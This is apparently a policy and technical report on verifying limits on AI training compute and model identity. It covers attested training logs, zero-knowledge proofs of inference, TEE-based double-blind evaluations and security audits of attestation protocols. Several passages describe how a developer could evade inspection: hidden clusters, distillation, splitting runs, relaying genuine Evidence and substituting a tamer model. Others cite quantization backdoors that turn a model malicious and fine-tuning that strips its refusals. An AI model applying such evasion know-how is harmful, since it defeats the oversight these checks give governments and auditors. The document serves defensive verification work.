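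Of the four proposals, only Sharif's has fields for both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Its sample values of 1.8 trillion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens would give 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations and put the example model over the limit. But the fields don't distinguish total from active parameters, or the size of the text from the amount of training on it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and if this one used a tenth of them, the figure would fall to 1.3 × 10²⁴. The figure would rise if the developer had trained on the text several times.

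**What attested logs could support.** The parties could agree on a training program that writes a log, and use attestation to check that the chips run it. If M's training took a million steps of 10 million tokens each, the program could write an entry every 1,000 steps. Each of the 1,000 entries would then cover 10¹⁰ tokens, or 6 × 10²¹ operations. It would contain:

- the digest of the weights at the start and at the end
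- the number of steps and the tokens in each
- a digest of the training data used.

Each entry's final weights are the next entry's starting weights, so the entries form a chain that leads to M's registered digest. The inspecting party can add up the tokens itself. It should also require the chain to begin with random weights generated from an agreed seed, so that it can recreate and hash those weights. Otherwise the developer could start the chain from weights trained in an earlier, unlogged run.

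Records of chip time would be a useful cross-check, but they can't prove the claim alone. Suppose each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and averages 40 per cent of that. M's training would then occupy 5,000 chips for about 35 days. At full capacity, those chips could have performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, so the record is compatible with a violation. The inspecting party would also need to know what fraction of the chips' capacity was used. None of the four proposals has a field for that, and there is no standard for evidence about GPU activity.

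**What a zero-knowledge proof would have to encode.** A full proof would cover the training itself. The digest of M's weights (m), the digest of the data (d), the seed and the number of steps (n) would be public. The batches of data (B) and the weights at each stage (W) would remain secret. The developer would have to prove that

W₀ = Init(seed)

Wᵢ₊₁ = Step(Wᵢ, Bᵢ) for every i from 0 to n − 1

Hash(Wₙ) = m and Hash(B₀, …, Bₙ₋₁) = d

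The limit itself is easy to check because the constraints fix the number of operations in each step, and anyone can multiply that number by n. Proving that the developer carried out every step is difficult. Even if each operation needed only one gate, the computation would be about 10¹⁷ times larger than the biggest circuits for which Frigo and colleagues recommend Longfellow.

The proof would also need exact rules for rounding. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0, while (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Chips that work in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, so two honest runs of the same program can end with slightly different weights and completely different digests. For the same reason, an inspecting party that repeated a logged interval might not get the recorded digest, and would need an agreed tolerance.

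Some proofs take much less computation but prove less. A developer could commit to two secret numbers and prove almost instantly that six times their product is below 10²⁵, but this proof would be only as reliable as the developer's word for the two numbers. A better compromise would be to prove that the developer holds the attested log's 1,000 signed entries, that they form a chain ending in M, and that their operations add up to less than the limit. At the speed that Frigo and colleagues report for Longfellow, proving possession of 1,000 signatures would take about 17 seconds if the time grew in proportion to the number of signatures. Proving these facts about the log would keep the details of the run secret, but the inspecting party would have to trust the chips that signed it.

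Logs and proofs cover only recorded runs. Suppose the developer trains a much larger model on a hidden cluster, using 10²⁶ operations, and then uses it to write much of M's training text, a technique called distillation. Many of M's abilities can then come from the hidden run, even if M's own log is complete and accurate. A digest of the training text would not reveal this, because it identifies the text but not who or what wrote it.

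The larger model may belong to another company. Sharif describes how three AI laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with another company's model. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, less than 0.2 per cent of M's training text. Sharif lists distillation among the threats that motivate his draft, but the draft's training-data record has no field for text that another model produced.

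Records of inference may also be incomplete. Tsyrulnikov numbers the receipts, so a missing number can reveal a missing receipt, but an unbroken sequence doesn't prove that the program issued a receipt for everything it did. Publishing receipts in a public log helps establish their order but doesn't reveal any that the operator never submitted.

For these reasons, an agreement would do better to limit a narrower quantity, such as the number of operations in the logged run that produced M from random weights. Inspectors could check that number with a good log. Checking the broader claim, that nobody used more than 10²⁵ operations on anything that contributed to M, would require finding hidden clusters and tracing the data.

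### What counts as an operation?

M's margin of 40 per cent is small enough that the developer's compliance depends on the counting rule. Each row below changes one thing about the basic estimate. The abandoned run and the synthetic text are hypothetical.

| What the rule counts | Operations | Below 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| The basic estimate | 6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| A multiplication and the addition after it as one operation | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
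| Also the calculations that chips repeat to save memory | 8 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Also a second pass through the same text | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also an abandoned run that got 80 per cent of the way | 1.08 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Also the work of a model with 10¹² parameters that wrote 2.5 × 10¹² tokens of the training text | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | No |

A rule would have to count the second pass, because those operations changed M's weights. The abandoned run is more debatable. It didn't affect M's weights, but the developer may have learned from it how to train M well. Counting such runs would require logging everything on the cluster and deciding which experiments belong to which model. But if the rule excluded them, developers would have a reason to describe useful preliminary work as a failure.

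The rule would also have to specify how to count operations in different number formats. Modern chips can perform several times as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, although each 4-bit operation does less work. Counting both equally would penalize developers for using 4-bit numbers. Weighting them differently would require the parties to agree on the weights and revise them for new chips.

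The most practical solution is probably to define the quantity as six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens the training program processed. This formula ignores some real work, including repeated calculations and the extra computation needed for long texts. But both sides could calculate it from the same log and get the same answer, which a count of "operations" would not guarantee.

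### When is a changed model still the same model?

Developers rarely deploy the file that training produced. M takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and quantizing it to 4 bits reduces that to about 50 gigabytes and changes the digest. But the digest identifies only the stored files, as Tsyrulnikov points out, so it doesn't capture quantization and other optimizations that can alter the chips' calculation while the model runs.

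Of the four proposals, only Sharif's has a record for quantization. The record links the digests of the original and quantized models, identifies the conversion tool and lists the largest and average errors in each layer. Those errors could be recalculated with access to both models, perhaps by a test program inside a TEE. Small errors don't guarantee the same behaviour, though. Sharif cites research in which attackers produced models that seemed harmless at full precision but behaved maliciously once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7 per cent.

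None of the four has a record for fine-tuning, although Sharif mentions it as a stage in a model's life. Fine-tuning M on 10¹⁰ tokens adds only 6 × 10²¹ operations, or 0.1 per cent of the original training, but it could remove M's refusal to help with weapons. The digest of M's weights file may still match the registered one after fine-tuning, because developers often store the adjustments in a small separate file, called an adapter, and load it alongside the original weights. Tsyrulnikov's list of hashed files could reveal the adapter if the operator included it.

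The right definition of identity depends on the rule it serves. For a limit on training, a model should inherit the operation count of the model it came from. If the developer trained M on another 7 × 10¹² tokens, the total would reach 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations. If the new file counted as a new model and started from zero, each stage would stay under the limit. Merged models also need a rule, since a developer can average the weights of two models that each used 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

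Ancestry is much less useful when the rule requires a safety test, because a little fine-tuning can invalidate the test result. For such a rule, the parties might list a few approved conversions, such as quantization with a particular tool and fixed settings, and require a new test after any other change.

### From thousands of chips to one training run

A token describes a device at one moment, but a training run lasts weeks and involves a changing set of devices. EAT can nest one token inside another, so a single token could hold reports from all 5,000 chips. The parties would still need rules for turning those reports into a total.

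The total depends on what each chip reports. Suppose the developer arranges the chips in 625 groups of eight. Each group processes its own share of the text, and the eight chips in a group each hold an eighth of the model and handle the same tokens. If every chip reported the tokens it had handled, the sum would count each token eight times and reach 8 × 10¹³. The estimate would then be 4.8 × 10²⁵, nearly five times the limit. If each chip reported only its own operations, the sum would be correct.

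Some reports will also fail for innocent reasons, such as network faults. With one report per chip per hour, the run produces 4.2 million reports, so if one in 100,000 fails this way, the inspecting party will see about 42 failures. By default, Messous and colleagues' profile requires the whole token to be rejected if any part fails. This is sensible when an agent wants access to a bank's data, but it would lead to the rejection of almost every honest training run. The profile lets deployments make exceptions, so two governments would have to agree on how many missing reports they could tolerate. Forty-two missing chip-hours out of 4.2 million could hide very little computation, but a week of missing reports from a whole group of chips could hide a good deal.

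Restarts also complicate the log. When a chip breaks down, the developer usually returns to the last saved weights and repeats the lost steps. The log then contains two entries with the same starting digest. An operator secretly running a second experiment from the same weights would produce the same pattern, so the rules should count both entries and require an explanation of what happened to the results of each.

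Current standards work covers only part of this. In early May 2026, RATS adopted a draft about using several Verifiers, according to the IETF's *new wg docs* mailing list. That could help to judge reports from different makers' hardware, but combining the Verifiers' verdicts is different from adding up the computation the hardware did. Tsyrulnikov excludes the problem altogether. His receipt covers one attestation report from the main processor's TEE, and he forbids presenting it as evidence that a GPU was protected, but GPUs do nearly all the computation in a training cluster.

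Finally, something has to tie the reports to the right run. Sharif's record of a model's weights includes a run identifier, but the provider chooses it. A developer could split a run under two identifiers to keep each half below the limit. The inspecting party would notice only if the log also contained digests of the weights, which would show that the second half started with the same weights the first half ended with.

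## Where have these components already been used to check an AI system?

Nearly all uses so far check a finished model as it runs, with the cooperation of the company that owns it. Several companies attest their AI services to customers, and in 2026 two outside bodies tested a Google model inside attested hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs of large models' answers are still research prototypes, although they have become much faster. Very little work has focused on checking training.

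### The double-blind test of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the cheapest model in its family, in which Google couldn't see the questions and the examiners couldn't see the model's weights. The aim was to prevent benchmark contamination, in which a model scores well because its developer has trained it on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit auditor, used unreleased prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry body MLCommons. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

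An ordinary TEE protects one user from the cloud provider, but the design in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) had to protect two users of the same machine, a developer and an examiner, from each other. If all the code were public, both sides could read it before sending any data, but the developer's inference code and the examiner's grading code can both contain trade secrets. The design therefore lets each side black out parts of its code, as long as those parts call only functions on an agreed list of basic operations, such as adding two arrays, that cannot send data over a network.

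The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the open-source program that coordinates the test:

1. One side rents and starts the protected machine. The only extra power this gives it is the ability to turn the machine off.
2. Each side asks the machine for a signed hash of its software and checks it.
3. Each side uploads its code and its secret data. The two can first exchange mock versions to make sure their programs fit together.
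4. Each side reviews the other's code, and a companion program confirms that the blacked-out parts stay within the list.
5. Once both sides approve, the machine runs the code and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

As in the consortium's clean rooms, the parties also need to limit what the result can reveal.

According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test of Gemini, took no payment, and gave Google a confidential report. Nobody published a safety score, so outsiders learned that the method worked but not how Gemini scored. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5 per cent, citing NVIDIA's own measurements. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck.

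The pilot also fell short of its design in ways that mattered more than speed. Rewriting Gemini's inference code to use only open-source layers was too much work, so some of Google's code was not inspected, which AVERI knew and accepted. The design requires each participant to verify the attestation report itself, but in the pilot Google's services signed and verified it. Google therefore acted as the Verifier as well as owning the model and running the cloud. The table shows how much of the system an outsider could examine.

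| Component | Supplier | Open to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections (TLS) | IETF standard | Yes |
| Coordination software (PySyft) | OpenMined | Yes |
| Operating system (Confidential Space) | Google | The source is open, but outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy because each build needs Google's private signing keys |
| Inference code | Google | Only in part |
| Service that verified the attestation | Google | Google ran it |
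| Processor firmware | Intel | No |

Trask and colleagues do not mention any IETF attestation format or Confidential Computing Consortium project, but Google's Rene Kolga worked on both the pilot and the consortium's clean-room blueprint. The consortium reported the pilot as industry news in its August newsletter.

Trask and colleagues also do not describe any check that the tested weights were the ones Google's customers use. Google had little reason to substitute a tamer model in a pilot with no published score, but a developer would have a strong reason to do so if its right to deploy a model depended on the result.

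The pilot is still a big advance on its predecessor. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute tried the method in 2024 with GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and part of a public biology dataset. The next step is to use many machines at once. The Gemini test ran on a single NVIDIA H100, whose 80 gigabytes of memory could not hold model M's 200-gigabyte weights file.

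### Looking inside the model

Examiners who only question a model can miss a capability that it conceals. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, an academic paper, proposes letting examiners study a model's internal calculations inside attested hardware, through a standard interface that does not reveal the weights. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts AI models in TEEs, describes a similar prototype by the think tank Pour Demain. The prototype runs vllm-lens, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute for examining a model's internals, in Tinfoil's protected containers. Examiners can record the model's internal values or change them to see how its behaviour responds. These values can reveal far more about the weights than a test score does, so the prototype restricts and monitors outgoing data.

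Academic prototypes rely on the chip makers too. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses Intel's attestation software for the main processor and NVIDIA's remote service for the GPU.

### Attested AI services already on the market

Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil already run AI services on hardware with trusted execution environments (TEEs), according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026). A program on the user's device checks the server's attestation, then opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the TEE. An auditor would verify and connect to a server in much the same way.

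Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for a phone. Apple publishes the software its servers run and records each version in a public log. A phone won't send data to a server whose software is missing from the log. Outside researchers can therefore examine the software that a server reports running, but they still depend on Apple for the hardware that produces the report.

Google's Private AI Compute is less open on this point. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of the field by the IT firm noze, quotes Google's rule that a server receives its credentials only after its attestation matches "internal reference values". If only Google has those values, the check protects Google's service, but outsiders have nothing to compare the attestation against.

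Gloria Z argues that because customers already pay for products with verifiable privacy, a verification regime could build on those products instead of asking companies to adopt costly compliance systems. She thinks the biggest remaining problem is that the hardware is difficult to audit. Her argument is persuasive for domestic audits, where a government may be willing to trust Apple or Intel, but weaker between rival states, because customer demand gives companies no reason to satisfy a foreign intelligence service.

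### Anthropic's signed outputs

In *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic committed to building a prototype of "provable inference" by 30 September 2026 to check whether its own systems are running the right model. The prototype would sign a model's outputs so that anyone checking them could attribute them to a particular set of weights. Anthropic was worried that sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own goals.

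According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), the prototype now runs on production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The company has also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks several methods can provide the assurance it wants and that the old name suggested only one.

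This is the closest any leading developer has come to checking its own models continuously, but the roadmap doesn't describe the method or the data formats, and it gives outsiders no way to check a signature. If Anthropic holds the signing keys, the system can warn Anthropic about an intruder but can't prove anything to someone who suspects Anthropic itself.

Anthropic has also explored attestation. noze describes a 2025 scheme by Anthropic and Pattern Labs in which a Trusted Platform Module measures each stage of a server's start-up, and a separate server releases keys only if the measurements match. Anthropic called it a sketch to start a conversation. In October 2026 the team at OPAQUE, which led the development of TRACE, announced that it was joining Anthropic. That may bring Anthropic closer to adopting open attestation formats, but the company has not committed to any.

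### How long does it take to prove an answer?

Zero-knowledge proofs could provide the same assurance without a trusted chip, if they were fast enough. In May 2026, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign presented work on speeding them up at a workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD). Chen's group had cut the time to prove one token from GPT-2 to 1.5 seconds, from about an hour three years earlier. Its methods included a compiler that handles many kinds of linear operation with a single type of constraint, and faster proofs for functions such as softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities.

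Other groups have since reported proofs for much larger models. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) measured several sizes of GPT-2 on ordinary processors. *Sable* (2026) presents a proof system for the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 and compares it with other systems, including FlashProve. The last column of the table shows each result converted to seconds per token.

| System | Model | Hardware | Source | Seconds per token |
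|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed test system | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 6.5 |
| Unnamed test system | GPT-2 Large, 774 million | 32 processor threads | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | 33 |
| zkPyTorch | Llama 3, 8 billion | One processor core | noze | 150 |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | NVIDIA A100 | *Sable* | 0.4 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One newer GPU | *Sable* | 0.02 |
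| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | NVIDIA H100 and 24 processor cores | *Sable* | 0.01 |

These figures are only roughly comparable, partly because the time per token depends on the length of the text. In the GPT-2 tests, going from 4 tokens to 32 raised the total time by a factor of only 1.8, so the time per token fell by more than a factor of four. Maverick also uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for any one token, so FlashProve has less computation to prove than the model's size suggests. Sable is not yet zero-knowledge. Its proofs show that the model's arithmetic was correct, including every rounding step, but they could leak information about secret weights.

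Proving is still much slower than running the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares published systems and finds slowdowns of roughly 10 to 1,000 times. FlashProve's slowdown is roughly 110 times, based on an estimate that the model takes 0.085 milliseconds to process a token. With 17 billion active parameters, each token requires about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, and the estimate assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

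At that ratio, nobody will prove every answer that a popular model gives, but an inspecting party could ask for proofs of a random sample. If the operator secretly used a different model for a fraction *f* of its answers, the chance of finding at least one of them in a sample of *k* would be

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With f = 1 per cent and k = 300, this is 95 per cent. At FlashProve's speed, proving 300 answers of 1,000 tokens each would take about 50 minutes on one GPU. The operator would have to commit to a complete list of its answers before it knew which ones the inspector would pick. Attested logs or network monitoring would be needed to ensure that the list is complete.

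The operator would also need to commit to the model's weights before anyone requests a proof. In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the developer does this when it publishes the model. The encoded weights take about 32 bytes per parameter, so model M would need 3.2 terabytes of storage, 16 times the size of its ordinary file.

### Cheaper proofs that prove less

Some researchers save time by checking only part of each calculation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover fixes its results first and then proves a sample of the model's layers. The method has been run on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, but only once. If an inspector checked 8 of that model's 80 layers, an operator that had tampered with one layer would have a 90 per cent chance of escaping detection. *NanoZK* (2026) also works layer by layer, and its developers acknowledge that full assurance requires checking every layer. Their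 figure of about 14 minutes for the smallest GPT-2 is projected from tests on smaller networks.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol in which the prover commits to all the model's internal values and reveals only those along one path through the network. This takes milliseconds, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a full run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The protocol's security depends on the assumption that different models produce distinguishable internal values, and an adversary with a state's resources would have good reason to look for exceptions.

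Claims of commercial readiness need similar care. The start-up Attestable announced in August 2026 that it had solved the problem of making proofs practical, and reported 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100. According to noze, Attestable calls these alpha results and converts the model's main calculations to 8-bit integers, so its proofs cover a slightly different model. The company has not named its proof system or published enough for others to repeat the test.

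*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports its own run of zkLLM's public code on a similar GPU. The run took about 25 minutes for 32 layers, nearly twice the 803 seconds that zkLLM's developers had reported for a model of 13 billion parameters. The settings differed, which may explain the gap, but a government that used published timings to budget for inspections could be badly wrong.

### Do any of these systems follow ZKProof?

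None of them appears to use a ZKProof specification, and ZKProof had not approved any before 2026. *ZKTorch* (2025), an earlier compiler from Chen's group, cites academic protocols and arkworks, an open-source library. *Seal, Then Sample* uses a modified version of DeepProve, another proof system for language models. It also uses self-generated test parameters for a commitment scheme that needs a trusted setup, which is acceptable in an experiment but not in an inspection.

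Researchers in this field share code, but it comes from individual projects rather than a standards body. A proof verifier written for one system can't check another's proofs. If two states each chose the fastest system available, each would have to study and trust the other's system.

### Running the calculation again

An inspector can avoid both special hardware and proofs by repeating the calculation and comparing the answers. Rounding differences between chips have made this unreliable, but Cankaya (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that a model's outputs are exactly repeatable if the right conditions are fixed. Cankaya predicted the exact results of language models on four types of NVIDIA chip, including the A100 and H100, by imitating each chip's rounding in software. The experiments used standard, unmodified open-source inference programs.

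If this holds up on large clusters, an inspecting party could demand an exact match instead of allowing a tolerance that could hide cheating. Somebody would still need the weights to rerun the model, and the two sides would have to agree on a secure cluster to do this on.

### What experts considered ready in May 2026

The research organization FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted more than 100 researchers and engineers at the AViD workshop in San Francisco on 17 May. The organizers' summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), singles out proving which version of a model is running as both feasible with current methods and commercially useful. An auditor could then tell whether the deployed model was the one that passed the tests.

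The summary, however, describes current confidential computing as generally impractical for large-scale training and for running the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes. Hardware makers are working on this. According to the Confidential Computing Consortium, NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal in October, which is meant to let leading developers run their models on other companies' machines without giving up control of the models. It could remove some of the size limits, but nobody has yet used it for an outside audit.

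The organizers thought real-time zero-knowledge proofs of a leading model's answers were becoming plausible "in coming years". The results published in November support this view, since Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though part of the gain comes from a faster GPU.

When the adversary is a nation-state, the organizers considered it insufficient to rely mainly on attestations from trusted hardware inside its own data centre. They suggested adding outside measurements, such as power use recorded by sensors. These reveal less detail, which may suit states that fear leaks. Researchers presented only initial work on classifying a chip's activity from its power use.

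### Training, and states that do not want to be checked

The *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) listed training as a direction for future research. The open questions in its programme included how to detect unreported training runs and how to count the computation in projects with several stages.

AICert, an open-source tool from Mithril Security, is a rare attempt to attest training. It uses a Trusted Platform Module to sign a record that ties a model's weights to the code and data used to train it. This is stronger evidence than a developer's signature on a list of data, because the record depends on measured software. But the module measures the host's software and not the GPU's calculations, and the owner decides which runs to certify.

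Proofs of training are at an earlier stage than proofs of inference. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for a 512-token test on models with between one and two billion parameters. This covers only the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, and not the updates to its weights. Model M's 10¹³ training tokens would fill about 20 billion 512-token passages. At 50 seconds each, proving only the forward passes would take one machine about 30,000 years, even if M were as small as the models in the test.

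If FlashProve's better ratio also held for training, so that proving a step took about 100 times as long as performing it, proving M's 35-day run on 5,000 chips would still take 500,000 chips for 35 days. A regime would therefore have to prove only a small sample of steps or, with less computation, prove facts about an attested log.

The trials also provide little evidence about how verification would work with an unwilling state, because their success depended on cooperation at every stage. Google provided the weights, the cloud and the verification service, and its lawyers and engineers spent time on the agreements and the code review. AVERI could not inspect part of the inference code, but it could accept the gap because it was helping to develop a method. An inspecting party would have to choose between a test it couldn't fully trust and no test. A state with something to hide could deliberately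 force that choice by claiming, as Google did in good faith, that rewriting the code was too much work.

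## How thoroughly have the specifications and code been tested?

Reviewers have examined some of these components closely, usually finding serious flaws, and others hardly at all. In 2026, researchers broke a method, used by several companies and a Confidential Computing Consortium project, for tying attestation to an internet connection. ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) reported that nobody had evaluated the main server TEEs under Common Criteria, the international scheme for certifying security products.

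Engineers may call a component "reviewed" or "verified" after any of four different activities:

| Activity | What reviewers try to establish | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public review of a specification | Whether the text contains mistakes or ambiguities | Anything that volunteers don't read closely |
| Formal analysis of a protocol | Whether a defined attacker can break a defined security property | Other attackers, other properties and errors in the code |
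| Audit of an implementation | Whether one version of the code has exploitable mistakes | Later versions and parts outside the contract |
| Evaluation of hardware | Whether a chip withstands a defined list of attacks | Attacks that the manufacturer excludes |

### Seven broken ways to attest over TLS

*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences against relay attacks, in which one server passes off another's Evidence as its own. All seven are part of designs that send Evidence during the setup of a TLS connection. The paper modelled each defence in ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks by an adversary who controls the network, and found that none of the seven prevented relay attacks.

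Van Lare (2026) explains in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the problem is timing. Two computers setting up a TLS connection derive the key that will encrypt their data only near the end of setup, so Evidence sent earlier can't refer to it. The seven designs put other values into the Evidence, such as the server's public key or a random number from the client. Sardar and colleagues conclude that Evidence sent during setup may never be enough by itself to tie a report to the data that follows.

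The model lets the attacker obtain the private key that software inside the TEE created for the connection. This is a strong assumption, but valid Evidence doesn't show that only the TEE holds the key. For example, the software might have generated the key from poor random numbers, since some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. An operator under inspection would have plenty of time to look for such a fault.

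Public review was slow to catch the problem. One IETF draft with a vulnerable design went through ten revisions before its authors withdrew it on 23 July 2026. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026) had listed the consortium's proof-of-concept code as vulnerable on 10 March, but the code's maintainers did not archive it until 22 July. Another company, Privasys, switched to sending Evidence after setup. In September, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and Meta's AI service vulnerable. They also say that a newer draft, which sends Evidence during setup and further Evidence afterwards, is still unsafe during setup.

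The flaw's main entry in public vulnerability databases has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, the same as Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in the software that protects web traffic. Sardar and colleagues list 14 published entries for this family of designs, some with scores above 9. Three entries record the same flaw in one product, Cocos AI, so there are somewhat fewer separate flaws than entries.

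The central result looks solid. The paper passed peer review at an academic security conference, and affected vendors acknowledged the flaw. Several IETF participants reproduced the attacks, some by building their own models. Sardar has a stake in the result because he promotes a rival design that attests after setup, but anyone can download the models and rerun them. Two governments could do so separately and compare results without trusting him or each other.

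### What a formal analysis leaves out

A formal analysis covers only the attacks that researchers check for. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, an earlier paper by Sardar and two colleagues, found diversion attacks on attestation over TLS, which redirect a connection from the intended server to a compromised one, and proposed a corrected design. The later study started from that design and found that relay attacks still worked on it.

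The flaws that formal analysis finds also depend on how much of the system is modelled. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms*, Sardar analysed how Arm's CCA and Intel's TDX produce their reports. Earlier researchers had modelled only the attestation protocol. When Sardar added the initialization phase, the analysis showed violations of integrity, freshness and secrecy for the set of components that Intel said users had to trust. A regime that commissioned such work would have to specify the model's starting point as carefully as the protocol, and ideally the model would start when the chip receives its keys.

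SEAT, which combines attestation with TLS, is the first IETF group with formal analysis in its charter, according to Sardar (2026). This should help the group reject unsafe designs before products depend on them. Formal analysis of a design won't show whether programmers have implemented it correctly.

Van Lare, a vice-president at the confidential computing company Anjuna, accepts the finding but objects to headlines that called the whole technology broken. He argues that the hardware still isolates data and that the Evidence is genuine. He recommends attesting each TEE first, giving a secret only to those that pass, and then building the connection from that secret, which he says rules out the attack. However, the secret also has to reach the right TEE over some channel, and he offers no formal analysis of that step. The Confidential Computing Consortium likewise complained in *Welcome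 to the July 2026 Newsletter* (2026) that recent industry commentary had "mischaracterized these technologies", but it didn't name the commentary.

Van Lare is right about where the flaw is, but the distinction does little to reassure an inspecting party, because a cheating operator would want to supply genuine Evidence from the wrong machine.

### The audit of WhatsApp's AI service

Meta runs WhatsApp's AI features, such as message summaries, in TEEs so that the company can't read users' messages. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four in detail:

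| Flaw | Possible consequence | Meta's fix |
|---|---|---|
| The system loaded some settings after the measurement | An insider could run malicious code while attestation still passed | Strict limits on what the settings may contain |
| The measurement left out tables that describe the hardware | The host could add a fake device that read protected memory | A new bootloader that checks the tables |
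| The phone trusted the patch level that the firmware reported | Old, vulnerable firmware could claim to be up to date | Reading the patch level from AMD's signed certificate |
| The report contained no fresh value from the phone | An attacker who broke in once could reuse the report indefinitely | Including a random number from each connection |

The third flaw also matters for the server that runs model M. If its Verifier took the firmware version from the firmware's own report, an operator with compromised firmware could report a higher version. The Verifier should therefore rely on a version number that the manufacturer has signed.

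Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly before launch. It chose not to fix the other eight, which were all low-severity or informational, and explained why in the audit report. Publishing the unfixed issues too makes the audit much more useful to outsiders.

The Trail of Bits audit was careful but missed the relay attacks, and Sardar points out that it did not use formal methods. Meta's fix for the fourth flaw put the client's random number into the Evidence, which is one of the seven bindings that Sardar and colleagues later broke using ProVerif. Meta's updated specification uses a different combination, but they broke that one too. The fix stops an old report from passing, which was the problem the auditors had identified, but it doesn't stop someone from relaying a new one.

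Trail of Bits attributes the flaws to the implementation rather than to TEEs themselves, and expects other companies to repeat them. The auditors think that testing the system with misbehaving components and malicious inputs would have caught many of the flaws. An inspecting party could turn the published findings into such tests and run them on any AI service whose operator claims it is attested.

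### A consortium project under audit

zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) records a review of the consortium's container project by two consultants between 26 May and 13 June 2025, or at most 30 working days between them. The client was Phala Network, the project's developer. The consultants examined the libraries that produce attestations and the files that make up dstack's operating system.

According to Phala's *Security Audit*, the most serious finding concerned the firmware that starts a confidential virtual machine. dstack used a configuration that trusted the host's virtual machine manager, the program that creates and controls virtual machines. In an inspection, the operator controls that program. Phala says it has switched to a configuration that doesn't trust the host.

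The consultants did not review everything. They recommended separate audits of the key management service, which controls which machines receive secrets, and of the library that checks Intel's signed reports. Phala had rewritten that library in another programming language. The consultants had already noticed that it didn't check whether Intel had revoked a key and that its checks for debugging access were incomplete. An inspecting party would depend on this library more than on any other code, since it checks whether Evidence is genuine.

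The audit also predates the support that dstack added in 2026 for more chips and two more cloud platforms. dstack's method of attesting over TLS should also be re-examined. It follows a design called RA-TLS, which puts the server's public key into the Evidence and the Evidence into a TLS certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* reports diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS, though dstack's version may differ in ways that protect it. ANSSI recommended RA-TLS in October 2025 as an example of an open protocol that companies should adopt, which suggests that an official endorsement can't replace formal analysis.

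### Interoperability, certification and firmware reviews

SPDM-RS was tested successfully against libspdm, DMTF's own implementation of the SPDM device authentication protocol. This is good evidence that the two teams read the specification the same way, but both could still have copied a flaw in it.

The Confidential Computing Consortium also reports that official guidance for FIPS 140-3 now recognizes SPDM's key exchange. FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption and signing. Recognition should make products that use SPDM easier to certify, but it doesn't certify SPDM-RS or any other product. A US agency could probably rely on such a certificate, but a rival government would want its own laboratory to repeat the tests.

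SPDM-RS also shows that formal methods need upkeep. Some of the tools its developers used to verify the code are no longer maintained, so they are evaluating two replacements, Kani and Verus. The project's score of 97 per cent on the Open Source Security Foundation's best-practices badge is much weaker evidence, because developers fill in the checklist themselves and it covers how they run the project rather than whether anyone has tried to break the code.

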